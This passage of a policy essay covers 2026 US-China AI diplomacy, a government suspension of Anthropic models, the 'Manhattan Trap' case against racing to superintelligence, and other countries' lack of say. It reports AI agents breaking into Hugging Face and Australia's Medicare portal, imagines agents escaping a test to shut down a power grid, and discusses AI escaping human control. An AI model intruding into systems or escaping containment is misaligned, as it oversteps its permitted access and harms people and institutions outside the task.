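American organizations got access back first. In late June the government let more than 100 US companies and federal agencies use Mythos 5, according to *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026). On June 30, 18 days after the order, Anthropic announced that the government had lifted the controls, and Fable 5 returned worldwide. Foreign organizations had to wait longer for Mythos 5, and Anthropic said it would work with the government to expand access to its international partners (MLex, 2026). The government had also asked OpenAI to limit its new GPT-5.6 to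 vetted partners, according to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026).

Losing access to a model like Mythos 5 makes it harder to find software weaknesses before attackers do. By May the US Treasury was working with the 11 largest banks to repair their software, and it planned to help smaller American banks next. A bank in Kenya may face the same attackers, but its customers don't vote in American elections. From July the bank could have used an open-weight model like Kimi K3, though K3 was much weaker at finding vulnerabilities.

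The government suspended two of the world's most capable models within days of their release, which contradicts the claim that nobody outside a frontier developer can stop it. But the order restricted access by nationality, which is a poor guide to how dangerous a person is. If Anthropic had been able to sort its customers by nationality, an American criminal could have kept using Fable 5 while a Kenyan hospital lost access.

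Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said afterward that the government had spent two weeks making sure Fable had "alignment" with US interests, which is not what researchers mean by the word. Anthropic has since promised to let federal agencies test its frontier models before release. That strengthens outside oversight of the company, but the oversight comes from a single government, which had just shown that it put its own country's security first.

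### What Trump and Xi agreed

Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Beijing in May, in Washington in September and in Shenzhen in November. The September summit produced the clearest written result, a White House fact sheet announcing a regular dialogue and a communication channel for AI incidents. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported that the two leaders had also agreed to call AI "super intelligence." The Trump administration uses the term for AI in general, while researchers reserve it for systems far beyond human ability.

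The purpose of the US-China dialogue is to "exchange views on risks and benefits," according to the fact sheet quoted in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026). Some people compared the incident channel to the Cold War "red telephone." But it was unclear what would count as an incident or what each side would tell the other, as Berkowitz (2026) pointed out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*.

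On November 10, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the two countries to exchange their best methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping "human judgment firmly in command," according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He also wanted to prevent misunderstandings between them. *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) reported that the dialogue included no commitment to slow AI development.

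The table separates what the governments wrote down from what officials only said.

| Result | Where it comes from | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Regular dialogue | White House fact sheet, September | Meetings, with the next due by November |
| Incident channel | White House fact sheet, September | A way to communicate, with "incident" left undefined |
| Exchange of testing methods | Bessent's prepared speech, November 10 | Nothing yet, since he only said he expected it |
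| AI to stay under human control | Xi's words in Shenzhen, reported by Chinese state media | Nothing specific |
| Humans involved in military decisions | Bessent's television interview, November 20 | Unclear, because there is no text |
| "Joint guardrails" | Trump's press conference, November 20 | Unclear |

The pledge on military decisions could be the most important of these, but VOA, the US government's international broadcaster, reported that no written statement from the talks included it. Bessent also described it in two ways, first saying that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, and then that no "major military operation" should start without a human. Under the second version, AI could choose a drone's targets once a war had begun.

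Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a think tank, told VOA that commanders under pressure could come to rely on a machine's recommendations unless governments define which decisions must stay with people. He said China's military wants to use AI to make decisions faster than its enemies can. The United States is moving in a similar direction. *Bessent* (Frudd, 2026) reports that in September it announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command to expand its use of AI and drones.

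The incident channel could still be valuable. Suppose an American company's agents escaped from a test and shut down part of China's power grid. Beijing might take this for an attack by the US military, and a quick call from Washington could prevent retaliation. But Washington can't explain an attack it doesn't know about, and in July OpenAI took more than a week to connect its agents to the Hugging Face breach. A channel between the United States and China also wouldn't have helped Australia when an OpenAI agent got into its Medicare portal.

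### Why neither government will slow down

The American government says it must not lose its lead. In June Bessent called China getting ahead the "biggest risk" on AI (Seth, 2026, *America's 'biggest risk' on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says*). In November he said that keeping American companies at the frontier was the best defense against Chinese models, which he blamed for every AI-based attack. He was wrong about who was behind every attack, because the agents that broke into Hugging Face in July were OpenAI's.

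Trump's other reason is economic. In Shenzhen he rejected "any form of globalist regulation." After the meeting there, he said that both countries wanted "reasonable" regulations, but that he would oppose any that would "destroy trillions of dollars of value." Trillions of dollars would be a low price for preventing a disaster that could kill everyone, but Trump didn't say whether he had that kind of danger in mind or a minor harm, for which the price would be high.

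Xi sounded more worried about safety. He said the two countries should prevent security risks and "ensure that AI remains under human control," according to the state news agency Xinhua, quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA para manter a IA* contrasted his call for cooperation with Trump's warning that regulation could harm innovation. But Xi asked for communication and coordination, which don't require either country to slow down. China also has a reason to avoid a joint slowdown, which could keep it behind the United States.

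The United States does support slowing China's AI development. On November 16, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, it tightened its rules to stop Chinese companies from using advanced American chips in other countries' data centers. Exporters now need a license to ship these chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia or Brazil, though companies based in the United States are exempt, according to Head Topics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*. China's commerce ministry said it was "strongly dissatisfied" and threatened countermeasures. The rule may help keep a dangerous technology from spreading, but it also restricts what five other countries can build because of a rivalry they aren't part of.

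Both leaders have reasons to put off the harder questions. George Chen, a consultant who attended the summit's business meetings, said the two sides might start with an easier subject to show results and build trust. He contrasted farm trade, where progress is fairly easy, with AI and chips, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.

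### The case against racing to superintelligence

Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, argue that the usual reasons for racing China to superintelligence are also reasons not to race. Supporters of the race make two assumptions. One is that superintelligence would give the first country to build it a decisive military advantage, even over a rival with nuclear weapons. The other is that governments understand this and act rationally to survive. If both are true, it seems that the United States must get there first. Katzke and Futerman accept both for the sake of argument and find three dangers:

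- **War.** If China expected an American project to make its nuclear deterrent useless, it would have reason to attack the data centers before the project was finished. China might hold back if it thought it could win, but then the race would be too close to leave time for safety work. It might also keep up by stealing the technology, but then the United States would have no decisive advantage.
- **Loss of control.** If AI improved gradually, rivals would have time to catch up or interfere. The advantage would therefore be decisive only if AI improved very suddenly, which would leave researchers little time to learn how to control it. A system that could defeat China's military could probably defeat America's too.
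- **Seizure of power.** The few people in charge of the system would have the same advantage over their fellow citizens as over foreign armies. The United States could win the race to protect democracy and lose its own.

Katzke and Futerman also show how racing can look rational for one country. In their example, the United States is about to build superintelligence and expects a 10% chance of losing control of it, which would threaten human survival. If it holds back, it expects a 20% chance that China will build superintelligence. It considers that outcome just as bad, whether China loses control of the system or uses it to dominate the world. A government that cares only about its own survival will prefer the 10% risk.

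People elsewhere have less reason to agree. Suppose that a Chinese system would also have a 10% chance of escaping control. If the United States doesn't build its own system, the chance of losing control is 10% of 20%, or 2%. Building one halves the chance of the outcomes the United States fears but makes loss of control five times as likely. A Brazilian who dislikes Chinese and American domination about equally would much prefer that the United States not build one. The externality argument applies to countries here, because the US government is willing to risk everyone's lives partly to avoid a loss that falls mainly on Americans.

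Katzke and Futerman think the two countries can avoid this outcome because each would rather hold back if the other does. In their illustration, each country gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, the racer gets 2 and the other gets 0. (Their printed table appears to swap these last two numbers, but their reasoning depends on this order.)

If a government thinks its rival will hold back with probability *q*, holding back is worth 10*q* on average and racing is worth 2*q* + (1 − *q*), or 1 + *q*. Holding back is better if *q* is above 1/9, so each government needs to be only about 11% confident that the other will hold back. That is why Katzke and Futerman think inspections could work without being perfect.

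### The case for an American lead

The 11% figure depends on how much a country would gain by racing alone. If the lone racer got 9 instead of 2, holding back would make sense only if each government were more than 50% confident that the other would do the same. If it got more than 10, racing would be better even if each government were certain that the other would hold back. Trump seems to think of AI this way. "Whoever wins SI wins," he said the day after meeting Xi.

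Some people think an American victory would be good for other countries too. Katzke and Futerman quote a 2024 essay in which Anthropic's Dario Amodei wanted a coalition of democracies to use AI to gain "robust military superiority" over its rivals, so that it could protect democracy from AI-powered dictatorships. Anyone who expects this outcome will value winning much more than Katzke and Futerman do. Their reply is that a country would first have to survive the risks of war and loss of control, and then keep its own leaders from seizing power. By September 2026, Amodei wanted democracies to seek agreements with authoritarian governments on slowing down AI development.

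A more modest argument for an American lead holds even if superintelligence wouldn't be decisive. Bessent said in May that he didn't think China would be discussing AI safety with the United States if China were leading. He wanted to set rules based on American practices and values and then "roll those out to the world," according to The Daily Signal's *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*. A lead could also give American developers more time for safety tests.

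This is the best reply to *The Manhattan Trap*, and Katzke and Futerman can accept much of it. They object to a race for superintelligence, and say the United States can keep a general technological advantage without racing. But a lead makes the world safer only if the leader gives up some of it to be more cautious. The US government has so far tried to extend its lead instead. American companies also race one another, so none of them can use the whole lead over China to stop and test.

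The modest argument also reveals a weakness in Katzke and Futerman's plan. They think inspectors could distinguish a superintelligence project from ordinary AI because it would need huge data centers and wouldn't yet be part of the economy. But in 2026, the companies closest to building superintelligence also sell AI to hundreds of millions of people. Much of their computing power serves those customers, and satellite images can't show whether a data center is doing that or training a model, so inspectors would need to go inside commercial data centers.

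To explain why governments resist that kind of access, Katzke and Futerman cite Coe and Vaynman, who found that arms control is rare mainly because inspections tend to reveal either too little to prove that a country is complying or so much that its rivals learn its military secrets. Katzke and Futerman hope that countries can keep military AI in separate buildings from the ones inspectors visit, but they admit that inspections would become harder if developers could train a model across many small sites.

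### The other 191 countries

A UN advisory body's 2024 report, *Governing AI for Humanity*, looked at participation in seven international efforts to govern AI, run by groups such as the G7 and the OECD. Of the UN's 193 members, 118 took part in none, and most of these were developing countries. Only seven countries took part in all seven.

Taking part doesn't guarantee much influence. Britain, Germany and Japan were among the seven, and their citizens lost access to Fable 5 in June along with everyone else. The UN's count may therefore understate how many countries have no real say over frontier AI.

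The UN General Assembly tried to include other countries in August 2025, when it created a scientific panel and a global dialogue on AI governance. The panel's 40 experts are supposed to summarize the evidence on AI's risks and benefits every year. The dialogue lets every member country discuss how to govern AI, with meetings planned for Geneva in 2026 and New York in 2027. Countries with few AI experts could learn from the panel how a model built elsewhere might harm them. But neither the panel nor the dialogue can inspect a developer or stop it from releasing a model.

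The US government opposes global governance of AI. In September, Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House science office, wrote about the new talks with China that international dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance." Stan reported that the United States had also asked the G20, a group of large economies, not to govern AI. A global regulator could deadlock or let authoritarian governments write rules that suit them, but Kratsios's position leaves most countries dependent on American and Chinese decisions that they can't appeal.

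### Would an agreement between two countries be enough?

Two countries can agree more easily than 193. Among 193 countries there are 18,528 bilateral relationships to manage instead of one, and any government could block a treaty that needed everyone's consent. An agreement between the United States and China would also cover most of the frontier, since Epoch AI estimates that they had about 90% of the computing power in the world's AI clusters in May 2025.

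Two rivals who distrust each other can still reach agreement on a shared danger. Katzke and Futerman cite a 1990 joint statement in which the United States and the Soviet Union set out to reduce the incentives for a nuclear first strike. The arrangement protected many people whose governments had no part in it. If the United States and China prevented an AI system from escaping control, Kenyans would be as safe from it as Americans.

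But the two governments might do too little to protect everyone. Suppose a joint slowdown would prevent harm worth 100, spread evenly across the world's population. The United States and China would avoid about 21 of that harm. If their governments considered only their own citizens, they might slow down at a combined cost of 15 but would refuse at a cost of 30, even though the world would gain a net 70.

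Other countries could change that calculation by sharing the cost or by using what leverage they have. Taiwan makes almost every leading AI chip, and the November rules show that the US government cares about data centers in Malaysia and Brazil. All three could offer to support an agreement in return for a role in inspections. Most of the 118 countries in the UN's count have little to bargain with.

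An agreement between the United States and China is least likely to help other countries when their interests differ from those of the two powers. During the June suspension, foreigners wanted tools to defend their computers, while Washington wanted to keep those tools away from its enemies. Australia needed to hear about an intrusion that posed no threat to China. The two governments could address the second problem without giving up much if they promised to warn any country whose systems their companies' agents enter. So far, Bessent has described the incident channel as a way for the United States and China to alert each other.
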